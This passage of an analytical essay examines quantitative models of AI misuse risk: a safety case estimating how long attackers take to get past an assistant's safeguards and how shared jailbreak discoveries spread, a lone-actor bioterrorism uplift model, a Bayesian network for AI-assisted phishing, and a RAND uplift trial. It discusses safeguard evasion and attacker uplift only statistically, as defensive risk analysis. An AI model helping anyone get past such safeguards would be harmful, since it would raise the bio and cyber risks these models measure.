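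Clymer and colleagues define E(r) as a random variable, but their equation for the protected assistant takes only one number, and they do not explain how to choose it. The choice can matter a lot. Suppose nine out of ten testers need 40 days to get past the safeguards and the tenth needs one day. The average is about 36 days. If every attacker needed 36 days on top of the 21 that the attack takes with AI, all the quitters would give up, the success rate would be 1%, and the uplift would be zero.

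If attackers differ in the same way as these testers, a tenth of the quitters will finish in 22 days. Assuming that this ability is unrelated to persistence, these attackers add 0.9 × 0.1 × 10% = 0.9 percentage points to the population's success rate. The rate is then 1.9%, almost double the baseline, and the expected harm is $9.5 million a year instead of $5 million. A company could avoid the error by calculating a separate success curve for each tester and averaging at the end.

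Real attackers may be better or worse at this than the testers. The safety case includes the claim that members of the red team are more competent "on average" than individual novices. An appendix sets a higher standard, that testers should be an *upper bound* on novices' skill. Testers can meet the first standard without meeting the second. If every tester takes 20 days, and attackers are split as before, with nine in ten taking 40 days and one in ten taking one day, the testers are better on average, at 20 days against 36. But one attacker in ten is faster than all of them, and the company would again estimate a success rate of 1% when the true rate is 1.9%.

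The tests give an upper bound only if, for every time limit, the share of testers who get past the safeguards within it is at least as large as the share of attackers who do. Comparing averages can't establish this, and the fastest attackers are the hardest to check because they are rare. Schuurman and colleagues describe the best-known lone actors, such as Breivik, as exceptionally capable and not representative of the 55 cases they studied.

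Clymer and colleagues design the tests to favour the testers. Testers may start with the easiest requests, while a real attacker needs particular answers in a particular order. Testers also learn how well each answer scored, have at least the resources of a novice, and earn more if they succeed. The company drops contractors who do much worse than the rest. These advantages should make the testers faster than a typical attacker, and may make them faster than even the best novices. But the company would need evidence about the fastest attackers to show that, and Clymer and colleagues do not suggest any.

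### Discoveries that spread

In the analysis so far, each attacker has to get past the safeguards alone. In practice, one person may find a general method and publish it, which would reduce everybody's evasion time at once. Clymer and colleagues recognise this danger and note that the person who finds the method may have no harmful intent.

The relevant comparison is therefore between the testers and everyone who looks for weaknesses, including people who are only curious. Suppose that one tester in a hundred can find a general method, compared with one user in a thousand. A team of 20 testers would have only an 18% chance of including someone who can, while 100,000 curious users would include about a hundred such people.

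A published method also makes attackers' outcomes correlated, although the model assumes that attempts are independent. Suppose that the 50 attackers each have a 1% chance of success while the safeguards hold and a 10% chance if the safeguards fail. There is a 10% chance that the safeguards fail for the whole year. Each attacker's overall chance of success is then 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9%. The table compares this case with one in which 50 attackers each have an independent 1.9% chance.

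| Result for one year | Independent attempts | Shared discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Expected successes | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Chance of at least one success | 61.7% | 45.5% |
| Chance of five or more successes | 0.26% | 5.7% |

As with the thousand attackers of one shared type, the expected number of successes is the same as under independence, but the successes cluster, which here makes five or more in a year about 20 times as likely. A company that cares only about expected harm can assume independence, provided that its estimate includes the chance of a shared discovery. If it tests the safeguards while they still hold, it will measure a success rate of 1% and expect 0.5 successes instead of 0.95.

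Clymer and colleagues respond by having testers keep working after the assistant's release, for months if necessary, and also look for methods already in circulation. If the estimated risk is heading for the limit, the company has one month to repair the safeguards or restrict access to the assistant. This is a sensible way to handle shared discoveries in particular, because a repair, like a shared discovery, affects all attackers at once.

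To check whether a month is soon enough, they simulate a sudden failure of the safeguards. Novices start their attempts at random times. On a chosen day, the assistant starts behaving as if it had no safeguards, and each novice's probability of success keeps rising from its current level, but at the faster pace. In the illustrative run, the risk takes three months to cross the limit, which leaves time to respond.

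That delay comes from the inputs, which are only illustrative. In the example, an attack with an unprotected assistant takes 21 days, so a novice who started on the day of the discovery would finish before the month was over. Clymer and colleagues accept that a month would be too slow to prevent harm that takes only a few days, and they leave such threats for future work. The month also begins only when the company notices the problem, which might not happen if a small group kept its discovery secret. The simulation has the same number of attempts after the discovery as before, although news that the safeguards have failed could well encourage more people to try.

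More testing would reduce uncertainty about how well the safeguards work at a given moment, but their effectiveness keeps changing. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), the rapid pace of development makes it difficult to evaluate safeguards under realistic conditions and to collect systematic data on their effectiveness. Clymer and colleagues describe their model as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They also warn that combining many conservative assumptions could burden companies with false alarms.

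### Later uses

Clymer and colleagues do not appear to have revised the model since 2025, and no company appears to have published a version with real numbers. In *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, AISI presents the model as one possible approach and expects developers to adapt it to other threats.

Murray and colleagues cite the work among attempts to quantify safety cases, and caution that simple ways of combining the arguments in a safety case often treat them as independent. This safety case uses expert assessment as evidence for excluding expert attackers, for the choice of test requests and for the model's inputs. If the same specialists make all these judgements, a misconception about who the attackers are could affect every one of them.

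SaferAI has also modelled AI-assisted cyberattacks, in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025). Those models have the opposite gap, in that they do not explicitly include an attacker's access to an AI model. SaferAI's researchers explain that this access depends in practice on whether the attacker can get past the AI model's safeguards, and that modelling it explicitly will become more important as safeguards improve. The evasion time E(r) could fill the gap, but each attacker group would need its own estimate because SaferAI's attackers range well beyond novices.

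## GovAI's model of lone-wolf bioterrorism

Clymer and colleagues leave experts out of their equation. A model from GovAI, a non-profit research organisation, treats experts as a separate group of attackers, who account for most of the baseline risk. The model, presented in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), estimates the yearly chance that one person, or a very small group, deliberately starts an epidemic, and how much that chance would rise if AI systems passed certain capability tests.

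It multiplies six quantities:

**expected annual deaths = A × L × O × R × E × D**

A is the number of people in an attacker group. L is the share of them who could make a known virus in a laboratory, O is the share of those who would also overcome the practical obstacles outside the laboratory, and R is the share who try in a given year. The product of these four is the expected number of attacks a year, counting only attempts that end in a release. E is the chance that a release kills at least 10,000 people, and D is the number of deaths if it does.

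The first four differ between three groups: people with a PhD in laboratory biology, people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM), and everybody else with enough money to try. Righetti's summary table gives these values:

| Quantity | PhDs | STEM graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, people in the group | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| L without AI | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
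| L with AI | 40% | 11% | 1% |
| O, with or without AI | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| R without AI, per million people a year | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| R with AI, per million people a year | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

E is 20% and D is 2.5 million for every group. In the AI scenario, a randomised trial has found that AI lets an extra 10 in 100 STEM graduates complete the laboratory work within three months, and a panel of judges has rated AI-assisted plans as satisfactory. The scenario has no safeguards.

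Righetti estimates the yearly chance of an epidemic at 0.15% without AI, with a 90% range from 0.02% to 1.4%, and at about 1.0% with AI, with a range from 0.15% to 13%. Six specialists and five superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting) reviewed a draft and gave their own estimates. Their medians were 0.1% without AI (0.01% to 1%) and 0.6% with AI (0.1% to 3.3%).

### What O measures

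The main text defines O as the rate of operational *success* and gives PhDs a higher value because they are better placed to succeed. The summary table instead describes O as the share who "would still be caught or otherwise stopped" (the wording varies slightly between versions). By that description, PhDs would fail twice as often as everyone else.

The baseline result is 0.17% on either reading, so only the results with AI help show which is right. With AI, the table's values give a yearly chance of an epidemic of 1.4% if O is the share who get through and 2.4% if it is the share who are stopped. The published figure is 1.0%, which is much closer to the first result. The label is therefore almost certainly a mistake, and the calculations below treat O as the share who get through.

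A smaller discrepancy is that O for STEM graduates and others is given as 33% in the summary table, 26% in the detailed tables, and 50% in the text. With 26%, the chance rises about sevenfold, from 0.16% to 1.14%, which nearly reproduces the published result. The calculations here use 33%, which gives a slightly larger rise.

### Each group's share of attacks

| Group | Attacks a year without AI | Share | Attacks a year with AI | Share | Ratio |
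|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhDs | 0.0060 | 69.6% | 0.0121 | 17.5% | 2 |
| STEM graduates | 0.0020 | 22.8% | 0.0436 | 63.3% | 22 |
| Others | 0.0007 | 7.6% | 0.0132 | 19.2% | 20 |
| All | 0.0087 | | 0.0688 | | 7.9 |

Fewer than one in a thousand people in this population have a PhD, yet PhDs account for about 70% of attacks without AI. With AI, the number of attacks by PhDs doubles, but their share falls to less than a fifth, and STEM graduates become the main source of risk.

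The baseline therefore depends mostly on the model's assumptions about PhDs, and the increase depends mostly on its assumptions about STEM graduates. Better evidence about one group would do little to improve the estimate that depends on the other. A government assessing the current risk should study PhDs, while an AI company deciding on safeguards should study STEM graduates.

### One average person instead of three groups

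Suppose a modeller treated all 220 million people as alike and used the average of each quantity. Without AI, this average person would have an L of 0.195%, an O of 33% and an R of 0.012 per million.

| Result | Groups kept apart | One average person |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks a year without AI | 0.0087 | 0.0017 |
| Attacks a year with AI | 0.0688 | 0.0335 |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic without AI | 0.17% | 0.03% |
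| Yearly chance of an epidemic with AI | 1.4% | 0.67% |
| Uplift as a ratio | 7.9 | 19.6 |
| Uplift as a difference | 1.2 percentage points | 0.64 percentage points |

Pooling makes the baseline five times too low and the ratio two and a half times too high, and it cuts the difference almost in half. A regulator using the pooled figures would wrongly reject the system under a rule against tenfold increases, and wrongly accept it under a rule against increases of a full percentage point.

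The cause is the covariance between skill and the rate of trying. Without AI, PhDs are ten times as likely as STEM graduates to attempt an attack, and those who try are about 40 times as likely to succeed. This covariance accounts for 79% of baseline attacks. Leaving out the link between L and O lowers the baseline by only about 7%.

Pooling distorts the ratio because it lowers the two results by different factors. AI helps the less skilled more, narrowing the gap in success between PhDs and STEM graduates from 40-fold to about sevenfold, and the gap in trying from tenfold to fivefold. This makes the covariance matter less, so the pooled result is about half the correct one with AI, compared with a fifth without it.

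Averaging the groups' ratios by headcount gives 20.2, close to the pooled ratio of 19.6. As with the thousand invented attackers, the correct weights are the groups' shares of baseline attacks, which give more weight to the PhDs, whom AI helps least.

### Whether experts really are likelier to try

The size of this correction depends on PhDs having a higher R, and the evidence for that is thin. Righetti reports several arguments from interviews, including that biologists are more aware that such an attack is possible, and that people who expect to succeed quickly have more reason to start than people who expect to work for a year and fail. Another piece of evidence is the 2001 anthrax letters, which the FBI suspected an anthrax researcher of sending.

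One reviewer assumed that people with technical degrees are *less* likely to become radicalised, partly because they tend to be more successful financially. Three others made similar arguments, and two took the opposite view.

If everyone were equally likely to try, and the total number of people trying stayed the same, there would be 0.0018 attacks a year without AI and 0.034 with it. PhDs would account for only 13% of the attacks without AI, and AI would multiply the number of attacks by 18.6 instead of 7.9. A different assumption about the motives of 150,000 people therefore more than doubles the estimated effect of AI, with no change in the assumptions about what AI can do.

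Respondents to a larger survey disagreed with the sceptical reviewers. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) questioned 46 specialists and 22 superforecasters, who thought people with PhDs were orders of magnitude more likely than others to attempt an attack. Righetti found some of these answers unreasonably high, suspected that respondents had misread the question, and used the survey only as an upper bound.

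### Differences within a group

Splitting the population into three groups removes the error from differences between the groups, but the twenty million STEM graduates still differ from one another. The model handles some of these differences better than others.

The model accounts for persistence explicitly, though outside the main equation. Righetti estimates that, of the people who put in at least a month of effort, 32% would continue for three months, 16% for six and 8% for twelve. These estimates serve the same purpose as f(t) in the safety case. Combining them with the success rate for each duration gives L. In the survey's median answers, 63% of STEM graduates' successes came from people who kept going for at least a year.

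Righetti accounts for persistence less carefully in the scenario with AI. A three-month trial measures success among people who stay for three months, but Righetti adds its 10-percentage-point gain to L for the whole group. By the model's own estimate, only 32% of STEM graduates who try would last that long. If nobody else benefited, L would rise by 3.2 points, to 4.2% instead of 11%, and the overall ratio would be 4.8 instead of 7.9. The true figure could be higher, because people who continued beyond three months might gain more than 10 points, and AI might help some finish sooner. Trials such as RAND's, with novices and technical participants, measure what people can do under trial conditions, so a modeller still has to adjust for those who would have given up.

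Laboratory skill and practical competence may also go together. The few STEM graduates who succeed in the laboratory without AI are probably unusually able or determined, so Righetti raises their O above the estimate for graduates in general. AI should raise O further, but it also lets less able people reach this stage. Righetti assumes that the two effects roughly cancel and leaves O unchanged. One reviewer doubted that laboratory skill and practical competence are linked, because a good scientist may be terrible at keeping a plan secret. Another found the two kinds of success too intertwined to estimate separately.

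One of the model's most important simplifications is that harm is the same for every group. The reviewers generally expected PhDs' attacks to be more dangerous. The median specialist and the median superforecaster both gave the groups different values of E, and one reviewer expected PhDs to be able to cause 100 to 1,000 times as much harm as STEM graduates. If the factor were 100, and everyone else did as much harm as STEM graduates, AI would multiply expected deaths by 2.1 instead of 7.9. This is because PhDs would account for nearly all the deaths with or without AI, and AI only doubles their attacks.

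### How the simulation combines the groups

Each group's inputs have their own 90% ranges. For example, R for PhDs ranges from 0.03 to 3 per million. Righetti runs 100,000 passes of the simulation, which has the same structure as the nested simulation with a thousand attackers.

One pass could draw high values for all three groups together, or it could draw each group's values independently. The published ranges point to independent draws:

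| Group | Median yearly attack rate without AI | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| PhDs | 0.35% | 0.02% to 6% |
| STEM graduates | 0.1% | 0.00% to 2% |
| Others | 0.05% | 0.00% to 1% |
| All, as published | 1% | 0.1% to 8% |
| All, if the groups moved together | 0.5% | about 0.02% to 9% |

If the groups' rates always rose and fell together, their percentiles would add up to the totals in the last row. The published range is narrower and its median is twice as high. Drawing each group's rate independently would have both effects, because the three rates would rarely all be low at once and one high draw would be enough to raise the total. The estimated number of capable people follows the same pattern, with a published range of 23,000 to 405,000, whereas adding the groups' percentiles would give 8,000 to 526,000.

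Independent draws make sense for errors that concern one group, such as a miscount of biology PhDs, but less sense for R, because the main reasons for doubting it apply to every group. Public records may miss many plots. For one poison, they show about 0.3 incidents a year in the United States, while some specialists Righetti interviewed believed that more than 10 people a year intend to use it. If records of biological plots are equally incomplete, R is too low for PhDs, STEM graduates and everyone else.

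The published range for attacks is based on independent draws for each group, and its top is 80 times its bottom. If the draws were fully correlated across groups, the top would be several hundred times the bottom. The right ratio is probably between these two, so the 90% range for the yearly chance of an epidemic, 0.02% to 1.4%, is likely too narrow.

The central figures are medians, but the best single estimate is the mean, as in the nested simulation. With a long upper tail, the mean can be far above the median. If the results are roughly lognormal, the distribution Righetti uses for many of the inputs, the means are about 0.35% without AI and 2.6% with it.

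The gap is wider for deaths. Righetti reports that expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year, and values the extra 12,000 at about $100 billion. On the same assumption about the curve, the means would be roughly 8,000 and 58,000, so there would be about 50,000 extra deaths. A company that compares expected harm with a limit needs the mean, and would understate the harm by a factor of about four if it used the medians.

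The reviewers' combined ranges also show little of how far the reviewers disagreed with one another. Each end of a combined range is the median of the answers that individual reviewers gave for that end, so the range reflects how unsure a typical reviewer was. Some reviewers gave ranges for the model's inputs that did not overlap. Their agreement with Righetti on the central figures is weaker evidence than it looks, because they had read the draft and its estimates before answering.

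### When AI changes the rate of trying

In the safety case, the number of attempts is the same with and without AI. Righetti doubles R for STEM graduates and others, reasoning that more people will attempt an attack if they know that AI makes success much more likely. R for PhDs stays the same.

Working through the table with only some of the changes shows how much depends on this:

| What AI changes | Attacks a year | Ratio |
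|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0087 | 1 |
| Only the rate of trying | 0.0113 | 1.3 |
| Only laboratory success | 0.0404 | 4.7 |
| Both | 0.0688 | 7.9 |

An increase in the rate of attempts adds few attacks by itself, because most of the additional people fail. If AI also makes them more capable, the same increase adds more than ten times as many attacks. About 43% of the total uplift comes from the interaction between the two changes, and a modeller who estimated each change separately and added the results would leave it out.

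No trial of AI's abilities can measure this part of the uplift, because the participants have already agreed to take part. The doubling is Righetti's judgement. One reviewer considered increasing R in the AI scenario but decided it would be too speculative, and two others raised the same concern. Another thought attempts would increase in every group, perhaps most among STEM graduates.

AI companies' own assessments describe the attacker in much less detail. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that its models were close to being able to help "novices" create known biological threats. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the model as having reached the company's threshold for non-novel chemical and biological weapons, which is lower than its threshold for novel ones. To estimate harm from either statement, a modeller would have to add how many would-be attackers there are, how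 able they are and how often they would try.

### The dispute over probabilities for terrorists' choices

Some risk analysts think that nobody should put a number on R. The argument began with a 2006 bioterrorism assessment by the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS). The assessment used an event tree, a diagram with probabilities for what might happen next at each branching point, including terrorists' choices.

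The National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) found mathematical mistakes in this work, models far more detailed than the data could support, and more basic problems with how it represented terrorists' behaviour. DHS promised to adopt all "credible, substantiated and actionable" recommendations. But it also published a technical reply, whose attachments included a letter to the president of the National Academies disputing one of the review's key recommendations.

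To represent the uncertainty around such probabilities, DHS drew 500 values for every branch, calculated a risk curve from each set and averaged the curves. In an appendix to the review, *Computational Example Illustrating the Replacement of a Joint Distribution of Arc Probabilities*, Wilson and Pollock showed with a small tree that using the average probability at each branch gives practically the same final curve. This shortcut discards the 500 separate curves, which show how uncertain the result is, but the committee saw no analysis that would make use of them. The shortcut also relies on the branch probabilities being independent, as they are in the example.

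In a 2010 article, Ezell and colleagues defended using probabilities to assess terrorism risk. They argued that every probability depends on what the analyst knows, and that a terrorist's decision is not fundamentally different from a machine failure in this respect. They proposed multiplying the probability of an attack by the probability that it succeeds and by its consequences, which is close to what Righetti does.

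Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, replied that terrorists, unlike machines, look for information and act on it, and might read the risk assessment itself. If attackers avoid whatever the defender ranks as most likely, they make the ranking wrong.

One of their invented examples is about differences between attackers. A defender has records of two types of attack, A and B:

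| Attackers | Success rate of A | Success rate of B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All together | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Elite and ordinary attackers both succeed more often with B, but A has the higher overall success rate because elite attackers have mostly chosen it. The defender sees only the bottom row and so concludes that A is the greater danger. If the defender strengthens protection against A and everyone switches to B, the overall success rate rises from 29% to 49%, assuming that the 91% figure, which is based on only eleven attacks, holds.

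This is an argument for separating attackers by skill, as Righetti does, but it doesn't settle whether a modeller may give each group a probability of trying. In another example, relevant to that question, an attacker can choose plan A, with a 30% chance of success, or plan B, with a 60% chance. Without further research, the attacker picks B and succeeds 60% of the time. An attacker who can find out beforehand whether each plan would work will attack only if at least one would. The chance of an attack then falls from 100% to 72%, but every attack succeeds.

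Brown and Cox call this the lowest risk to the defender because the attacker sometimes gives up. But by their figures, the chance of a *successful* attack has risen from 60% to 72%. The example suggests how AI could lower R and still increase harm, by telling people which plans are hopeless. A model that estimates R and success separately would not easily represent this. Righetti recognises that people's chances of success affect their willingness to try, and suggests linking the two in a formal sub-model in future work.

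Ezell objected that the critics had only restated limitations that he and his colleagues had already described. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, answered that he had refuted none of their examples. Ezell also wanted intelligence analysts' estimates of the probability of an attack to account for what terrorists know. Brown and Cox thought this might be worse than useless when the attacker knows things that the analysts don't.

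Their alternative is to consider every probability that fits the available information and choose the action whose worst expected result is least bad. Applying this to Righetti's model shows which conclusions depend on R. If all the rates of trying were ten times too high or ten times too low, which the published ranges for PhDs and STEM graduates allow, the uplift as a ratio would hardly change, but the uplift as a difference could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 11 percentage points. A company that has promised to keep the added harm below a fixed limit would therefore be relying on one of the inputs Righetti considers hardest to estimate.

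## A Bayesian network for AI-assisted phishing

Righetti's model has fixed inputs for each attacker group, and a modeller would have to revise them as new evidence came in. In January 2026, researchers proposed using Bayesian networks, a kind of model designed for such revisions, to set cyber risk thresholds. These thresholds are the levels of risk at which an AI company would add safeguards or hold a system back. The researchers illustrated the idea with phishing, in which an attacker sends a deceptive message to get someone to click a link or give away information.

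They had reviewed companies' existing thresholds and found many too vague to measure. Companies refer to "meaningful" help to attackers without defining it, and often don't say whether they mean help to novices or to experts. Among those that specify a skill level, Amazon's threshold refers to moderately skilled attackers and Google DeepMind's to highly skilled ones. Many companies also compare a new model with earlier AI rather than with no AI, so a series of small increases can add up to a large one that would not show up in any single comparison.

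### The variables and their probabilities

A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each node is a variable and each arrow runs from a variable to one it influences. Each node has a table of probabilities for its states, given the states of the nodes that point to it. When someone observes one of the variables, a computer uses these tables to update the probabilities across the network. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* explains that SaferAI's cyberattack models also use such a network for baseline risk, with benchmark scores as evidence of uplift.

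The phishing illustration includes these variables:

| Variable | What it concerns |
|---|---|
| Threat-Actor Profile | The attacker |
| AI Linguistic Mastery | How well the AI system writes |
| Lure Credibility | How convincing the message is |
| Increase in volume due to AI | How many more attacks there are |
| Technical Email Filtering | The target's defences |
| Defense Detection Rate | The target's defences |
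| Defender Adaptation Speed | The target's defences |
| Whether an employee opens a malicious email | The outcome |

The researchers would take the probabilities from past incidents, academic studies, tests of AI models and expert opinion. Where data are scarce, they would treat an expert's estimate as if it came from a certain number of imaginary observations, with a larger number for a more confident expert. An algorithm would then combine the imaginary observations with real ones, which would outweigh the expert's opinion as they accumulate.

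### One attacker or many

The Threat-Actor Profile variable describes the attacker. It could cover skill, resources and intent, but the simplest version would have two states, low skill and high skill. Suppose a modeller gives them probabilities of 60% and 40%. These and the other numbers about attackers' skill below are invented.

A 40% probability of high skill could represent variability, meaning that 40 in every 100 attackers have high skill and the other 60 have low skill. It could also represent uncertainty about one unidentified attacker, such as the sender of a particular email, whom the modeller is 40% confident is highly skilled. The network gives the same results for both until somebody adds evidence.

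If 40% of attackers are highly skilled, an analyst who picks an attacker at random should be 40% confident that the attacker is highly skilled. But if each low-skilled attacker sends ten times as many emails as each skilled one, the analyst should be only about 6% confident that an email picked at random came from a skilled attacker. A modeller therefore has to specify whether the percentages refer to attackers or to emails.

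The researchers seem to intend the probabilities as degrees of belief. They describe a network's distributions as structured expert assessments "rather than calibrated frequentist probabilities", and the outcome they chose concerns one employee and one email. But their sample threshold refers to a "dramatic shift in the threat landscape", which is a change in the whole attacker population. They also suggest using studies that count how many attackers AI would move to a higher level of capability. A single profile node would then have to represent both a belief about one attacker and the composition of the population.

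### Updating after one attack

Suppose a security team receives a phishing email that looks like expert work. Highly skilled attackers produce such emails 80% of the time, and low-skilled attackers 10% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the sender is highly skilled is now

**(0.4 × 0.8) / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.1) = 0.84**

The team's confidence that this attacker is skilled should therefore rise from 40% to 84%.

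The estimated share of skilled attackers in the population should hardly change. If the team knew for certain that the share was 40%, one skilled attack would not change it at all, because a population with many skilled attackers will produce some skilled attacks. If 40% is an expert's estimate, the team can use the researchers' imaginary observations. Say the estimate is worth 100 attackers, 40 of them skilled. The email adds one more attacker, who counts as 0.84 of a skilled one:

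**(40 + 0.84) / (100 + 1) = 40.4%**

This assumes that the sender is a random member of the population. The size of the change depends on how much the expert's estimate is worth:

| Imaginary attackers behind the estimate | 90% range for the skilled share before the email | Best estimate of the share afterwards | Confidence that this sender is skilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17% to 66% | 44.0% | 84% |
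| 100 | 32% to 48% | 40.4% | 84% |
| 1,000 | 37% to 43% | 40.04% | 84% |

All three experts would have entered "60% low skill, 40% high skill" in the profile node. Those percentages do not show how sure each expert is about the population, so the modeller also needs to ask for a range.

It is a mistake to update a network that has only one profile node and then read the 84% as the share of skilled attackers. Doing so amounts to assuming that all attackers are of the same type, as in the misreading of the thousand invented attackers. The estimate for the whole population would then swing with every email. If the next email came from someone else and showed no sign of expertise, the supposed share would drop from 84% to 54%.

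A modeller can prevent this by adding a node for the skilled share of the population, with arrows to a separate profile node for each attacker. The expert-looking email then raises confidence to 84% that its sender is skilled, but it raises the estimated share, and the confidence that any *other* attacker is skilled, to only 40.4%. This network has the same structure as a nested simulation, with the share in the outer loop and the individual attackers in the inner one. The researchers' proposal allows for this, as they note that networks mixing continuous variables, such as a share, with discrete ones, such as an attacker's type, might suit risk thresholds best.

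The separate nodes also prevent a modeller from counting the same attacker many times. A hundred emails from one person provide a lot of information about that person but very little about everyone else. The researchers cite the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry association, which recorded about 1.13 million phishing attacks in the second quarter of 2025, roughly four times as many as in the same quarter of 2020. An analyst who treated each attack as a new attacker would become far too confident about the population of attackers.

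Attacks that make the news are not a random sample either. The researchers warn that industry reports may exaggerate some threats, including phishing, to increase demand for security products. They also propose checking whether a network given only earlier data would have predicted newly reported AI-assisted hacking campaigns. This is a reasonable test of whether the network allows for such campaigns, but a few famous cases would be weak evidence about how many attackers are skilled.

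### How AI hides an attacker's skill

The jump from 40% to 84% depends on low-skilled attackers rarely producing expert-looking emails on their own, and AI can change that. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) sent people four types of email and measured how many clicked the link. The click rate was 12% for ordinary scam emails from online databases, 54% for emails written by human experts, 54% for emails AI produced without help, and 56% for AI emails that a person had helped with.

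Someone with little skill could therefore get an expert's results by leaving the work to AI. Suppose AI raises the chance that a low-skilled attacker's email looks like expert work from 10% to 70%. An email that looks like expert work would then raise the team's confidence that the sender is skilled only from 40% to 43%. A team that still used the old 10% would mistake many AI-assisted novices for experts, and after enough emails it would conclude that the share of skilled attackers had grown.

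Whether that conclusion is wrong depends on what "skilled" means. If it means what people can do without AI, their profiles stay the same and AI changes how likely people with each profile are to succeed. If it means what they can do with AI, some people move from one profile to the other. A modeller who changed both the share of people in each profile and their chances of success could count some of the uplift twice.

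### Uplift for novices and experts

The click rates also show why the profile node needs a connection to the outcome. Suppose low-skilled attackers send ordinary scam emails without AI and fully automated ones with it, while skilled attackers write their own emails without AI and work together with AI when they have it. Suppose also that every attacker sends the same number of emails.

| Attackers | Click rate without AI | Click rate with AI | Uplift as a ratio | Uplift as a difference |
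|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low skill | 12% | 54% | 4.5 | 42 percentage points |
| High skill | 54% | 56% | 1.04 | 2 percentage points |
| Population with 40% high skill | 28.8% | 54.8% | 1.9 | 26 percentage points |
| Population with 84% high skill | 47.4% | 55.7% | 1.2 | 8 percentage points |

The last row shows what happens if a team mistakes its 84% confidence that one sender is skilled for the share of attackers who are skilled. After a single email, its estimate of the uplift would fall from 26 percentage points to 8. The correct update puts the share at 40.4% and leaves the uplift at about 26 points.

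If no path of arrows connects the attacker's profile to the outcome, the outcome's conditional probability table would contain only averages across attackers, 28.8% without AI and 54.8% with it. Those averages could be the same if AI helped every attacker equally, so nobody could learn from the network that nearly all the benefit goes to novices, which a company would need to know when deciding which users to restrict.

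The averages would also be wrong for a target with different attackers. If 90% of the people attacking a bank were highly skilled, the click rate would rise from 49.8% to 55.8%, an uplift ratio of only 1.1. If the network connected the attacker profile to the outcome, an analyst could account for this by changing only the share of attackers with each profile.

A profile that described only skill would hide differences in resources and intent in the same way. The illustrated network also ends when the employee opens the email. To estimate expected harm, a modeller would have to add the number of emails, the later steps of the attack and the damage, and let each depend on the attacker's profile.

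The conditional probabilities can also become outdated quickly. An earlier paper, *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), reported click rates of 19% to 28% for ordinary scam emails, 30% to 44% for emails written by the AI model GPT-4, and 69% to 79% for emails that people wrote with an expert method. Combining GPT-4 with the expert method gave 43% to 81%. At that time, AI on its own could help a novice, but an expert who let it write the emails would have done worse. A year later, AI matched the experts in Heiding and colleagues' experiment. AI models have improved greatly since 2024, so a modeller would need new measurements for both novices and experts.

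### Limits of the approach

The researchers built small "toy" networks, including the phishing one, as illustrations and say that a full network would take much more work. They found plenty of relevant information in reports by companies, governments and academics, but extracting and combining it would be laborious. Data on AI-assisted incidents are often unavailable, and experts disagree about how serious some of the threats are.

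They also found no standard method for turning the results of AI tests into probabilities. Doing so is even harder when attackers differ. A benchmark score may show what an AI system can do by itself, but the network needs estimates of how much the system helps a novice and how much it helps an expert, and these could be very different.

Practical networks often simplify events to success or failure, which leaves out partial successes and some interactions between variables. Modellers also have to keep reviewing both the arrows and the probabilities, because attackers change their methods. No objective data exist for checking whether a network correctly identifies intolerable risk, so the researchers suggest partial checks, such as asking experts whether the structure makes sense and comparing the results with those of red teams.

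They overstate one advantage of a Bayesian network over Monte Carlo simulation, which is that it can work with scarce data whereas simulations typically need historical records. Murray and colleagues run simulations on expert estimates, and a Bayesian network with little data relies on experts just as heavily. The network's real advantage is that it lets the modeller revise many linked estimates at once in a consistent way, provided that the modeller has specified whether each probability describes one attacker or the population.

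Even a network with accurate probabilities would not determine how much risk is too much. The researchers think society should decide that, and note that people harmed by cyberattacks usually have little influence over the companies and governments that set the limits.

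## RAND's trial with novices and technical participants

Modelling novices and experts separately requires knowing how much AI helps each group. The most direct evidence comes from human uplift studies, which compare how well people perform with and without AI. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes one that RAND ran for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026.

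RAND studied 157 people in two skill tiers, novices and "technical participants", and randomly gave half of them access to AI. The trial had no tier for expert hackers because AISI wanted to know about less skilled attackers. The challenges involved networks, operating systems and software vulnerabilities, and three "attack chains" each combined several steps into a complete simulated attack. The AI models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

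| Result with AI compared to without | Novices | Technical participants |
|---|---|---|
| Completion of the easiest attack chain | 18 percentage points higher | 5 percentage points higher |
| Speed of those who completed a challenge | 2.2 times as fast | 1.4 times as fast |

Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. The estimated gains in completing a chain were generally not statistically significant, and neither were the speed ratios.

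AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" and think AI gave people some mixture of basic skills and motivation to carry on. If AI has the same effect on attackers, it changes how long they persist, which Clymer and colleagues treat as fixed in their safety case.

### Spread, interval and difference between tiers

The size of the trial helps to explain why the results were not significant. Suppose the 157 people were split evenly between the tiers, so that each tier had about 39 people with AI and 39 without. Suppose also that AI raised completion of the easiest chain from 20% to 38% among novices and from 50% to 55% among technical participants. The split and the four rates are invented, but they match the trial's gains of 18 and 5 points. They give these results:

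| Quantity | Value | What it describes | With ten times as many participants |
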